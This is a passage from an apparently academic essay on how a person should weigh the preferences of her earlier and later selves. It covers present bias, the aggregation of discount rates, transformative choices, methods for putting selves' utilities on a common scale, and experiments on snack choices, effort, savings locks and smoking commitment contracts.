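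She accepts both trades and ends up worse off on both days. Foresight doesn't help, because if she refused Monday's trade, she would still accept Tuesday's and be left with 70 and 20, which on Monday she likes less than 50 and 50.

Adding a fixed weight for continuity doesn't remove the problem, because it has the same effect as a link that never fades. Alice could avoid exploitation if she became more patient over the years at exactly the right rate. But Ahmed sees no reason why someone's concern for the next ten days should depend on how long she has already lived, and connectedness doesn't explain why it should.

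Pettigrew replies that being exploitable doesn't make a person irrational. His picture of the self lends this some support. If Anna made the first trade on behalf of a group and Ben made the second, the group would lose, but we wouldn't conclude that either of them had reasoned badly. People whose values change are often open to such losses, and we don't usually conclude that their values should never change.

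Alice's loss is a sign of inconsistency, but it is also bad by the unanimity criterion, even if no single choice was irrational. On Monday, on Tuesday and afterwards, she prefers 60 and 60 to 50 and 50, so every self would support a friend who could block both trades. That seems a good reason not to reset the weights every day, at least where only amounts of well-being are at stake.

### Averaging different discount rates

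The same arithmetic causes trouble when a group averages the preferences of people who are each consistent. Suppose one person discounts each year by a factor of 0.9 and another by 0.5, and they must choose together between 10 units of utility each and 14 units each a year later.

| | Patient (0.9) | Impatient (0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | **10** | **10** |
| 14 in one year | **12.6** | 7 | 9.8 |
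| 10 in one year | 9 | **5** | 7 |
| 14 in two years | **11.3** | 3.5 | **7.4** |

When both rewards are at least a year away, the group plans to wait for the 14. When the year has passed, it takes the 10. Neither member has changed his mind, since the patient one always wanted to wait and the impatient one never did. The group's choice changes because the impatient member gives distant rewards so little weight that the patient member has most of the influence over plans for them. The patient member loses that advantage as the rewards get closer.

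Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) proves that any weighted sum of the utilities of people with different discount factors produces a present bias of this kind. The published version (2015) also proves, more generally, that a group of such people must be time-inconsistent if the method of combining their utility functions respects unanimity and makes no one a dictator. Jackson and Yariv also asked experimental subjects to choose for other people with different discount factors. Three quarters showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent.

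Jackson and Yariv suggest that a person may be a collection of motives with different degrees of patience. If so, she could be present-biased even though none of her motives is. Setting β to 1 would then not recover what she "really" wants, since β would only roughly describe the disagreement between her motives.

Despite the theorem, a group can average its members' preferences and still keep to its plans. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency, or keeping to one's plans, from time invariance, which means that moving every date forward by the same amount leaves preferences unchanged. A group can be time consistent without being time invariant if it carries its original weighting forward instead of averaging afresh each year. In the example, this means multiplying the patient member's weight by 0.9 each year and the impatient member's by 0.5. A year later the group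 would still choose the 14. After ten years, however, the impatient member would have about 0.3 per cent of the weight, and so almost no say in new plans.

### Choices that create the self who judges them

Pettigrew writes that he has struggled for more than a decade with whether to adopt a child. He prefers his present life, but if he adopted, he would probably come to prefer being a parent. Edna Ullmann-Margalit called choices that change people's values "big decisions", and the philosopher L. A. Paul calls the experiences that change them transformative. As Pettigrew says, we tend to side with the earlier self in cases of temptation, but these changes in values are deeper and last longer than those temptation causes, so we have less reason to favour the earlier self.

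People often settle such questions by saying "I'll be glad I did it". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's objection to this reasoning. It seems fine for someone deciding whether to go for a run. But suppose Deborah wants a baby and has a virus. A child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, while a child she conceives in three months will face no such risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but this is plainly a bad reason not to wait. For the same reason, it would seem wrong for a government to steer Pettigrew into adopting merely because he would approve afterwards.

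Averaging helps to explain what goes wrong. Suppose Deborah currently assigns a utility of 2 to conceiving now and 8 to waiting, and would later rate life with her child at 9 either way. With equal weights, conceiving now averages 5.5 and waiting averages 8.5. Her later gladness counts, but it doesn't favour conceiving now, because she would be just as glad if she waited.

Sometimes every option leads to regret. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh has planned a novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Krister Bykvist described a similar predicament about marriage. Cheragh can't choose the decision she will endorse afterwards, because she won't endorse either, but she can still compare averages. If writing the book has a utility of 6 now and 3 later, and not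 writing it has a utility of 4 at both times, then with equal weights she should write it, by 4.5 to 4.

Burri reports that Paul and the philosopher Sarah Moss both doubt that we can adequately predict how a wholly new kind of experience will change our outlook, so people may not be able to supply such numbers in advance. Pettigrew's framework can treat this as ordinary uncertainty, because each possible outcome s includes what the person will then value. If Aneri thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of coming to rate police work at 10 and a 40 per cent chance of rating it at only 2, her expected later utility is 6.8. With equal weights, police work then scores 4.9, and she should choose conservation. But she would have to take those probabilities largely from what has happened to other recruits, and Paul objects that a person who makes a life-changing choice from such statistics isn't choosing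 authentically. This seems more of a drawback than a refutation, since ignoring what usually happens to recruits would not make Aneri's choice any wiser.

A more serious problem is that the rule can favour a choice because it creates a self who is very easy to please. Suppose police training made the later Aneri so passionate about conformity that she rated police work at 100. Under the rule, Aneri should then join even if her later self had just over 2 per cent of the weight, although her present self would be appalled by the prospect. Weighting the selves by connectedness could prevent this only by giving the later self almost no weight, even though that self might have to live with the decision for thirty years. Pettigrew could reply that nobody's desires are that strong, but to say so he needs one of his methods for measuring both selves' desires on a common scale.

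## Whether two selves can be put on a common scale

The averages in the last section took each self's numbers as they stood. In the 100-unit example, that gave a best division of 22.2/33.3/44.4. Suppose we double the first self's utility function, so that she contributes 2 ln c₁ + ln c₂ + ln c₃. She still ranks every division, and every gamble between divisions, exactly as before. But the sum becomes

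2 ln c₁ + 2 ln c₂ + 2.5 ln c₃,

and the best division is now 30.8/30.8/38.5. The first self gets over 8 units more because we wrote down the same preferences differently.

Pettigrew compares putting two selves on a common scale to working out the Earth's average temperature from Celsius readings in the north and Fahrenheit readings in the south. The thermometers are easy to reconcile because water freezes and boils in both hemispheres, and two shared points fix both the zero and the unit. For two selves, we likewise need two points at which we know how their utilities compare. Schelling doubted that anyone could find them. Pettigrew thinks a person can often find them for her own selves, even when she couldn't for two strangers.

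### Why selves might be easier to compare than people

Robbins's main argument was that A can't look into B's mind. A woman of forty-five can come closer to looking into her own mind at twenty-five, because she remembers wanting to travel and being miserable when a trip fell through. At twenty-five she could also look forward, though less reliably. The two selves share a body, so a hot iron would burn much the same nerves. Robbins thought it merely convenient to assume that two people have equal capacities for satisfaction, but the shared body gives some reason to assume it for one person over a few years. Many of a person's values will also last. Aneri may become a police officer and come to love conformity, but she will probably still prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla.

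Schelling would reply that whoever compares the selves is always in one state or another. He described a half-awake person's map of preferences as only partly lit, and an overexcited person's as too bright in places. He also asked whether surgeons who ignore a patient's screams, as the patient had asked them to, should tell themselves that pain is short and life is long, and "not bother even to measure my pain's intensity".

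This argument is about bias, and a biased judge can still be judging something real. We might correct for the bias if we knew its direction. But the argument weakens the appeal to memory and anticipation, since comfort and pain may distort both.

### How people remember cold water

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether people judge past pain accurately from memory. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature slowly rose to 15 °C, which most of them still found painful. The order of the trials varied between students. Throughout both trials, they used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The researchers then told them they would have to repeat one of the trials and asked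 them to choose which.

Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, though anyone trying to minimise pain would have chosen the short one, since the long trial contained all the same pain and more. The first minute was about equally bad in both trials, with average dial readings of 8.44 and 8.34 at its end. In the last 30 seconds of the long trial, the reading fell by 2.65 on average. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

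Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they hardly used the information. One muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues called the choice a mistake. They doubted that any student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have left his hand in the water.

Later research supports the general pattern. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between people's ratings of a past experience and its most intense and final moments. The experience's duration had essentially no effect, and the average of all its moments predicted the ratings about as well as the peak and the end did. Memory therefore seems a reasonable guide to how bad an experience typically was but a poor guide to how much of it there was, which is a serious weakness when judging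 whether an hour of agony is worth enduring.

Other people may do no better. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of colonoscopies that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. The length made no significant difference to the patients' later ratings of their pain, and it was also unrelated to the doctors' and nurses' ratings.

The cold-water experiment also counts against complete scepticism. To say that memory misled the students, we have to accept that readings of 8.44 in one trial and 8.34 in the other meant roughly the same discomfort, even though a different dated self turned the dial each time. Few people would object to that comparison. But the students' values didn't change in those few minutes, and a comparison across twenty years of changing values needs more support.

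The researchers left open which preference should count. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain at the end of a procedure just to improve their memory of it. But most patients who had been through the procedure both with and without the extra pain would choose the longer version again, and we usually think people who have experienced both options are the better judges.

### Imagining being the other self

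Harsanyi proposed a method that doesn't depend on memory. The person giving away the concert ticket can ask himself whether he would rather be Anna with the ticket or Ben with it, where being Anna includes having Anna's tastes. He is then ranking pairs (o, i), where o is an outcome and i is the person who experiences it. Philosophers call such rankings empathetic or extended preferences.

If the giver can also rank gambles over these pairs, he can measure both friends' utilities on one scale. He assigns 1 to being Anna with the ticket and 0 to being Anna without it. If he finds being Ben with the ticket exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of being Anna with it, and being Ben without it as good as a 30 per cent chance, then Ben's utility is 0.8 with the ticket and 0.3 without it. Ben would gain 0.5 and Anna would gain 1, so Anna gets the ticket. The giver must respect each friend's own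 preferences, so he can't decide that it is better to be Ben without the ticket when Ben wants it.

The method looks more natural for selves, because a woman of twenty-five can expect to be forty-five, whereas the giver will never be Ben. Even so, Pettigrew doubts that it works where we most need it. He asks whether he could accurately judge which would be worse, to be himself now and lose his job, or to be the parent he might become and see his child lose a job. L. A. Paul has argued that nobody can make such a judgement before becoming a parent.

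Judges may also disagree. A second giver could respect both friends' rankings and still put Ben at 0.9 and −0.4, so that Ben would gain more than Anna. A woman might think at twenty-five that being a mother who can't pay for her child's school is a small misfortune, and at forty-five that it is a disaster. Greaves and Lederman, in *Aggregating extended preferences* (2017), examine what happens when people's extended preferences differ. Combining them into one ranking leads back to a problem like Arrow's.

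Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, rejects the method altogether. He argues against economists who hold that preferences are our only source of information about well-being, and who hope to get comparisons from preferences about whole lives. He concludes that their view rules out comparisons, and takes this as a reason to give it up. A defender of comparisons can therefore agree with Robbins that choices don't settle them, but deny that choices are our only evidence.

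Pettigrew has a similar solution. He thinks a desire has a real strength, which we can recognise by its effects. The more strongly someone wants a thing, the more she hopes for it, the more disappointed she is to lose it, and the more she will risk to get it. He quotes Harsanyi's remark that if someone has risked his life to get a university education, he must value it very highly. Risk alone can't provide a common scale, because a man who cared little about anything, including his life, might take the same gamble. Hope and disappointment are more promising, since we can at least ask whether someone feels them more strongly than she used to.

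### Looking for something that stays the same

The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested a method for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Different theories of rights disagree about how bad various violations are, but they may agree about outcomes in which nobody's rights are violated. If they agree that one such outcome is better than another, those two outcomes can serve as fixed points on a common scale, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a temperature scale.

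To use Ross's fixed points for selves, we would need two outcomes that each self values exactly as much as the other does. Pettigrew shows that eating chocolate ice cream and eating vanilla can't play this role for Aneri. A complete description of an outcome includes her career, and she will value every complete outcome differently once she is a police officer. A vaguer outcome such as "I eat chocolate ice cream" doesn't help, because its value is an average over the careers she might have while eating it. Suppose chocolate adds 1 to any outcome. Before she chooses a career, she rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5, so she values the vague outcome at between 4 and 6. Once she is an officer, she rates police work at 10 and knows that it is her job, so she values the same outcome at 11.

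What may have stayed the same is the *difference* that chocolate makes. If o and o′ are alike except that Aneri eats chocolate in o and vanilla in o′, she can say that

U₀(o) − U₀(o′) = U₁(o) − U₁(o′),

where U₀ is her utility function now and U₁ her later one. This fixed interval gives the two selves a common unit but no common zero.

A common unit is enough for a sum if the same selves exist whatever the person decides, just as it was for Anna and Ben. But Aneri's later police self exists only if she joins the police, so she needs more than a common unit. With equal weights, police work scores 6.5 and conservation 5. Subtracting 4 from everything on the police self's scale leaves all the intervals unchanged but lowers police work's score to 4.5, so Aneri should then choose conservation.

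The three selves in the 100-unit example exist whatever she does, so a fixed interval should be enough to compare them. But we have to choose which interval to fix. We could assume that each self cares equally about doubling consumption in her own period. The utility functions then stay as we first wrote them, and the best division is 22.2/33.3/44.4. Or we could assume that all three selves care equally about doubling consumption in the third period. We then have to double the first two selves' functions, and the best division is 25/37.5/37.5. Her choices are consistent with either assumption, but her present bias means that both can't be true.

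As a common unit, money has the same weakness. Peitler and Schlag show this for consumer surplus, the standard measure that adds up people's gains in money. Suppose Anna would exchange a bottle of wine for three loaves of bread, and Ben would exchange one for half a loaf. We can give Anna a bottle or Ben two loaves. Anna would gain more if we measure in loaves (3 to Ben's 2), but Ben would gain more if we measure in bottles (4 to Anna's 1).

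### Matching a change against a difference

Pettigrew's own solution, which he calls matching intervals, asks a person how much her liking for something has changed. She answers by comparing the change with a difference between two things at a single time. If it equals the difference between o₂ and o₁ on her earlier scale, then

U₁(o₂) − U₀(o₂) = U₀(o₂) − U₀(o₁).

Once we have chosen a scale for U₀, we can use this judgement to find U₁(o₂). A second such judgement, about another outcome, fixes the zero and the unit of U₁.

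Suppose Aneri once rated a dull job at 1, police work at 3, conservation at 5 and her dream job at 8. After some years in the police, she says her liking for police work has grown by the gap she used to see between the dream job and the dull one. That gap was 7, so police work is now at 10. She also says her liking for conservation has fallen by the gap she used to see between conservation and the dull job. That gap was 4, so conservation is now at 1. The last section simply assumed these numbers.

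Pettigrew thinks we can reasonably expect people to make such judgements, because they don't have to know the absolute strength of any desire. This is the most convincing of his methods. Two judgements fix the scale, so we can use a third to check them, an advantage he doesn't discuss. If Aneri says that her liking for the dull job hasn't changed, but her gambles as a police officer put it halfway between conservation and police work, at 5.5, something has gone wrong. A mismatch like this would count against the comparison, whereas Robbins complained that nothing could count against a comparison of this kind.

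However, the check wouldn't detect a consistent bias. If Aneri remembers all her old enthusiasms as weaker than they were, her answers may agree with one another and still be wrong. The students misjudged their pain after a few minutes, and she would be recalling desires from years ago. Aneri also has to choose a career before the self who could make these judgements exists. She could ask experienced officers how much their own liking for the work had grown, compared with differences they remember. She would have to assume that she would change as they did, but she wouldn't have to compare their utilities with hers.

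### Setting the worst at 0 and the best at 1

Range normalisation, also called the zero-one rule, sets each self's worst option at 0 and best at 1, then adds the rescaled utilities. No one has to remember or imagine being another self. Doubling the first self's utilities no longer changes the result, because her range doubles too. The method assumes that both selves find their own worst options equally bad and their own best options equally good.

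Pettigrew objects that normalising makes a person's utility depend on what he can imagine. Suppose Michael's worst option is at 0, lemon ice cream at 5 and his best option at 10, so the ice cream normalises to 0.5. He then imagines worse and worse tortures. Once he thinks of one at −10, the ice cream rises to 0.75, though he likes it no better. Kimmy imagines more and more wonderful lives, so her normalised utility for ice cream falls. Pettigrew accepts that some people who survive a calamity soon report being as happy as before, perhaps because they have seen how much worse things can be. But he takes this as evidence about how they use the scale when they answer, not about how much they value their lives.

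Range normalisation always gives a tie when there are two options and two opposed selves. Each option is best for one self, which scores it 1, and worst for the other, which scores it 0, so both options total 1. The method therefore can't help with Ahab, because the result is the same whether the iron would burn him for an hour or for a second.

A third option can break the tie. Call it z, and suppose the utilities are as follows.

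| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| One self | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The other self | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One self, normalised | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| The other self, normalised | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Normalised sum | 0.25 | 1 | **1.5** |

Now y beats x, because including z shrinks the gap between them on the first self's scale, even though neither self has changed her mind about x and y. If z is available, it wins. If it then becomes unavailable, y still beats x as long as we keep counting z as a possibility, but x and y tie if we normalise again over the remaining options.

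An option that nobody would choose can also determine the result. If we replace z with an option that the first self rates at −3 and the second at 0, the normalised sums become 1 for x, 1.75 for y and 0 for the new option. A friend who favoured y could therefore make it win by adding an option that the first self rates low enough.

### Deriving the rule from Arrow's conditions

Peitler and Schlag argue for range normalisation by weakening Arrow's conditions. Their planner ranks the options on a menu S, drawn from a larger set A of possible options. Like Harsanyi's judge, she satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and respects agreement. Her ranking must also be anonymous, meaning that it stays the same if people swap preferences.

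Two more conditions restrict the information she can use. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, she must ignore preferences about options outside the menu. Under menu independence, which Arrow assumed without stating it separately, her ranking of two options must stay the same when other options are removed from the menu. No rule meets all five conditions.

Peitler and Schlag think the last two requirements are too strict. The example of the dying child among the kindergarten children shows why preferences about unavailable options can matter. To show that the menu can matter too, they borrow Amartya Sen's example of someone who politely declines the last apple in a basket but would take one if there were two.

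They then weaken one condition at a time, using the idea of a *comparable* option. An option is comparable to a set of others if each person finds it exactly as good as some option or gamble from that set, so no one finds it better than their best option in the set or worse than their worst.

| | Theorem 1 | Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition kept in full | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Menu independence |
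| Condition weakened | Only *comparable* options can leave the menu without affecting the ranking | The planner need only ignore preferences about *comparable* options outside the menu |
| Resulting rule | Add utilities normalised over the menu S | Add utilities normalised over all possible options A |

In each case the rule is the only one that meets the conditions, provided there are at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, so three selves would need at least ten options.

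The proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which does not determine the weights on people's utilities. Peitler and Schlag find these weights by considering a menu with one option for each person. Each option is best for that person and equally bad for everyone else. The people's positions are symmetrical, so an anonymous planner must be indifferent between the options. She can be indifferent only if everyone's normalised utility has the same weight. The weakened conditions then let Peitler and Schlag extend the equal weights to other menus.

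The two rules can choose different outcomes. In the kindergarten, x gives four children one extra toy each but lets the fifth die, while y keeps the fifth alive. If the menu contains only x and y, the first rule gives x a score of 4 and y a score of 1, so it chooses x and the child dies. The second rule's range also includes possible outcomes in which each of the other children dies. On that wider range, one extra toy adds very little to a child's score, so the second rule chooses y.

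Peitler and Schlag apply the first rule to a present-biased person, assuming that her later selves don't care about the past. Like the equal-weight sum, the rule recommends consumption that rises over time. We can't apply it directly to the 100-unit example, because ln c falls without limit as c approaches zero, so no self has a worst option. If we guarantee her at least 1 unit in each period and let her leave some units unspent, the rule recommends 18.7/31.8/49.6. Raising the guarantee to 10 units changes the recommendation to 20.7/32.7/46.6, even though both divisions give her more than 10 units in every period.

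This derivation stipulates a comparison rather than discovering one. Anonymity here requires more than impartiality, because the planner must treat two parties alike whenever their preferences have the same structure. If one self felt every joy and pain ten times as strongly as another, the planner would have to ignore the difference. Peitler and Schlag acknowledge that each rule makes a normative judgement about what is allowed to matter, and that no single rule suits every case. They recommend the first rule for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve, and the second for public policy. They also warn that a planner who is free to tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

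A stipulated scale can still be useful, because two selves who disagreed about everything else might accept it as a fair procedure, as people accept one vote each without believing that all voters care equally. But it doesn't answer Schelling's question of whether the pain was worse than the death.

### How exact a comparison has to be

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, proposes a middle position that ranks people's physical and mental states by how well off someone in each state would be, but leaves some pairs unranked. He argues that this fits our intuitions about other people, about one person's preferences over time, and about changes in her psychological identity. Some comparisons seem easy. Greaves and Lederman observe that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and by more than a child gains from an extra scoop of ice cream.

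Rough comparisons can settle some of the conflict in the 100-unit example. Without a lock, the woman consumes 50, 33.3 and then 16.7 units. The first self prefers this to equal thirds by 0.06 on her scale, while the second and third selves are worse off by 0.35 and 0.69 on theirs. Equal thirds therefore gives the higher total utility unless we multiply the first self's utilities by more than 17. If the later selves care about past consumption as much as their own, the multiplier only has to exceed a number just under 4. Someone unsure whether the first self's utilities should count half or twice as much as the others' can still conclude that equal thirds is better.

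She can't use such a rough comparison to choose between equal thirds and 22.2/33.3/44.4. If the later selves don't care about the past, equal thirds is better when the first self's utilities get more than about 1.65 times the weight of each other self's, and worse when they get less. Her memory and imagination are unlikely to be accurate enough for her to determine whether the right weight is above or below that figure.

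## What experiments show about reversed and changing preferences

Suppose an office worker orders an apple for next Tuesday afternoon, then takes a chocolate bar when Tuesday comes. She may have known that she would want the chocolate and preferred that her later self have the apple anyway. In that case her selves are in conflict, and a friend who wants to help has to decide between them. But she may instead have misjudged how hungry she would be, or missed lunch because of a long meeting. If the misjudgment or the missed lunch fully explains the switch, her two selves would have agreed had they known the same facts, and nobody needs to weigh one against the other.

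### Snacks ordered a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose from apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts for a snack to be delivered a week later. Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most were hungry. The snack would arrive at one of those two times. A week later, the researchers told everyone they could have any snack they liked.

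Of the 99 people who had asked for fruit, about 70 now took something less healthy. Only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit.

| When choosing in advance | When the snack arrived | Asked for fruit in advance | Of these, switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% |
| Satisfied | Hungry | 44% | 82% |
| Hungry | Satisfied | 56% | 69% |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 74% | 62% |

Changed circumstances can't explain most of this. Some people will have missed lunch that day and others will have eaten too much, so surprises like these should have shifted their choices in both directions.

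Mistakes explain some of these reversals. Among people choosing a snack to be delivered after lunch a week later, 74 per cent asked for fruit if they had just eaten, but only 56 per cent did if they were hungry. Being hungry when they chose gave them no reason to want chocolate after lunch the following week.

The last row of the table is the best evidence of conflict. These people had just had lunch both times they chose, so they could predict their later appetite from their current one. Even so, 62 per cent of those who first asked for fruit changed their minds. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the desire is because they feel it, but they demand a restraint from their later selves that they don't demand of themselves now. Some of the employees may have been too optimistic about their future willpower.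 They would then have been wrong about what they were going to choose, but they would still disagree with their later selves about what to have.

Waiting a week matters even though both snacks would arrive at the same moment, because the effects on health come later than the pleasure. Read and van Leeuwen give an example with a β of one half. A healthy option yields 25 units of satisfaction at once and 200 later, and an unhealthy one yields 100 at once and 100 later. On the spot, the healthy option is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150. A week ahead, all the satisfaction is still in the future, so β halves all of it, and the healthy option is worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100.

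The experiment also slightly supports the view that plans themselves influence later choices. Many employees felt they should take the snack they had ordered, until the researchers reminded them they were free to choose. Of the 50 people who were satisfied both times, about 15 ended up with fruit. Of the 50 who were satisfied when the snack arrived but had been hungry when they ordered it, only about 9 did. The two groups had similar appetites when they ate but differed in what they had planned. However, the groups are small, and Read and van Leeuwen noticed the pattern only afterwards.

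### Putting off work and waiting for money

Choices about money are a poor test of present bias, because someone who receives $100 today can save it and someone who has to wait can borrow. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, tested choices about unpleasant work instead. They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks of copying out blurry Greek letters and playing short games of Tetris, with each task taking just under a minute. In the first week, participants divided tasks between the second and third weeks at several rates of exchange. At one rate, each task done in the second week saved one and a half in the third. In the second week, they divided the tasks again. The researchers then picked one of the divisions at random, and participants had to carry it out. Everyone who finished the study received $100, so participants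 were choosing only when to work.

The 80 people in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the second week when they chose in advance, but only 24.1 when they chose on the day. These choices imply a β of about 0.89, much closer to 1 than the one half in the 100-unit example. The same people's choices about money implied a β of 0.97 to 0.99. The 2015 published version of *Working over Time* also concludes that people are considerably more present-biased about effort than about money.

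Augenblick and colleagues classed 56 per cent of participants as present-biased about work, but 29 per cent had the opposite bias and chose more work when the day came than they had chosen in advance. A participant's bias about work did not predict her bias about money.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, doubts that the effort experiment measured present bias, because participants made their first division in a laboratory and their second online, and because people respond in complicated ways when chance determines which of their choices will count. Later evidence on the role of chance suggests that the experiment may have understated the bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, both two days ahead and when the work was about to start. Present bias was far greater when workers knew for certain that their choice would take effect.

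Halevy's own experiment shows how easily a change of circumstances can pass for a conflict between selves. He asked economics students in Vancouver how much they would have to receive in a week's time to give up $100 today. He also asked how much they would have to receive in week 5 to give up $100 in week 4. When week 4 came, he asked the second question again. A student is time consistent if she gives the same answer both times. But a student who changes her answer isn't necessarily present-biased, as these patterns show. (The dollar amounts are only illustrations.)

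| | Asked at the start: today or next week | Asked at the start: week 4 or week 5 | Asked in week 4: week 4 or week 5 | Students, out of 117 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | $104 | $104 | $104 | 41 |
| Impatient whenever the money is immediate | $106 | $103 | $106 | 3 |
| Has become more impatient since the start | $104 | $104 | $107 | 18 |
| Impatient at the start, but keeps to her plan | $106 | $103 | $103 | 8 |

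The remaining 47 students fit other patterns. Only the second row matches the β-δ model, in which the person's attitude to delay stays the same and only the date moves. The students in the third row showed no special liking for immediate money at the start, but a month later they were less willing to wait. They may have run short of cash. Halevy found 37 students who became less willing to wait when week 4 came, and 18 of them had at least once taken the immediate $100 whatever the alternative, as someone short of cash might. The students in the last row may have doubted at first that the experimenters would pay, which would make them want the money at once but give them no reason to change their plans later.

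Halevy's results count against estimating β from choices about money and then correcting people's decisions by setting β to 1. If a student takes $100 now because her rent is due, the long-run criterion shouldn't be used to overrule her. Stigler and Becker's advice to look for a change in prices or incomes before a change in tastes works well here. It works less well for the snack choices, since the employees who had just had lunch both times were in much the same situation.

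### Who wants a lock

A person who expects only her circumstances to change should want to keep her options open, so a wish to give up options is better evidence of inner conflict than a preference reversal is. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, use this to separate five explanations for why people say in surveys that they would wait for money next year but not this month. Such people may be tempted, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, or present-biased, as in Strotz's. They may also attach different importance to particular dates, be unsure about the future, or have answered carelessly. Only temptation and present bias imply that they would want to restrict their later choices.

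Ashraf and colleagues worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 clients a savings account that they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account. Of these clients, 202 (28 per cent) accepted, and nearly half of those who did were saving for Christmas, a birthday or another celebration. Women who had reversed their preferences in an earlier survey were more likely to accept. Men showed a similar but weaker pattern, which could have been due to chance. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in a control group, though the difference was only about $8 a person.

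The account also addressed Strotz's worry about leaking roofs by letting clients withdraw money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away from the area. They had to produce a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official document, so a later self couldn't simply claim an emergency. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

However, some clients may have wanted a locked account to keep money from a husband, or to have an excuse when relatives asked for a loan. That would be a conflict between people, not between one person's selves. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) avoided most of this problem in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, because their contract concerned the client's own smoking. The same bank approached smokers in the street and invited them to deposit money for six months. The bank returned the money if they then passed a urine test for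 nicotine, and gave it to charity if they failed.

Eleven per cent of the smokers who received the offer signed up, and they put in an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income. Smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not. More persuasively, the difference was still between 3.4 and 5.7 points in a surprise test after a year, six months after the contract had ended. Nothing was restraining the later selves by then, but some still chose not to smoke. This supports the defenders of precommitment, though the bank may have helped in other ways. According to J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary from a research network that runs randomised trials, it isn't known how much of the effect came from the money at stake and how much from frequent visits by deposit collectors.

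But 66 per cent of those who signed up failed to quit. Suppose a man signs the contract, smokes as much as he would have anyway, and loses his deposit. His earlier self didn't get what he wanted, and his later self is poorer. Both would have done better without the contract, so by the unanimity criterion it was a mistake. Some clients who failed said they had spent less on cigarettes, and those who failed had generally deposited less than those who quit, which limits the harm.

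The economist Anett John found much the same among savers in *When Commitment Fails* (2020). Low-income people in the Philippines could promise to make regular deposits and choose their own penalty for stopping. Of those who signed up, 55 per cent stopped and paid the penalty. John argues that they only partly understood their lack of self-control, and so chose penalties too small to keep them saving.

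In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues cast more doubt on what such contracts reveal. In an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 participants, they offered some contracts under which people would lose out financially unless they went to the gym often, and others under which they would lose out unless they went rarely. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. A planner who wants her later self to exercise has no use for a contract that penalises exercise, so many of these people probably didn't think the offer through, or liked the idea of committing to something. When participants were made more aware of their own time inconsistency, fewer wanted a contract.

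The effort experiment is more encouraging on this point. In the fourth week, participants could choose to make it much more likely that their advance division would be the one that counted. When this cost nothing, 47 of the 80 chose it. That is close to what coin tosses would produce, but those who committed had put off an average of 3.6 tasks in the first round, compared with 0.9 for the others. Hardly anyone would pay 25 cents for the commitment. On average, it would only have stopped them from postponing a few minutes' work by a week, so their refusal to pay doesn't show that they cared little about self-control.

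People also won't pay for a commitment device if they don't expect to need one. An effort experiment by the economists Zachary Breig, Matthew Gibson and Jeffrey Shrader ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency, and its results were consistent with optimism about future work. Someone who wrongly believes that next week's work will be easy, or that she will feel more like doing it, could correct the mistake by looking at her own record.

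These experiments weaken the claim that the planning self has authority because she plans. Elster took her ability to restrict the other self as a sign that she was the authentic one, but in these experiments she often restricts the other too little, or in both directions at once. Her aims may still be good, since a man who signs a contract to stop smoking that he has no hope of keeping can be right to want to stop.

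### Changes that last longer

The employees in Amsterdam would probably have asked for fruit again if the researchers had offered to return in another week. A parent's new concern for her child's schooling, by contrast, is a lasting change, and one question is whether people predict such changes.

Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 for *The End of History Illusion* (2013). They asked some how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than people ten years younger predicted. In one experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others would pay $80 to see, in the coming week, the band that had been their favourite ten years ago.

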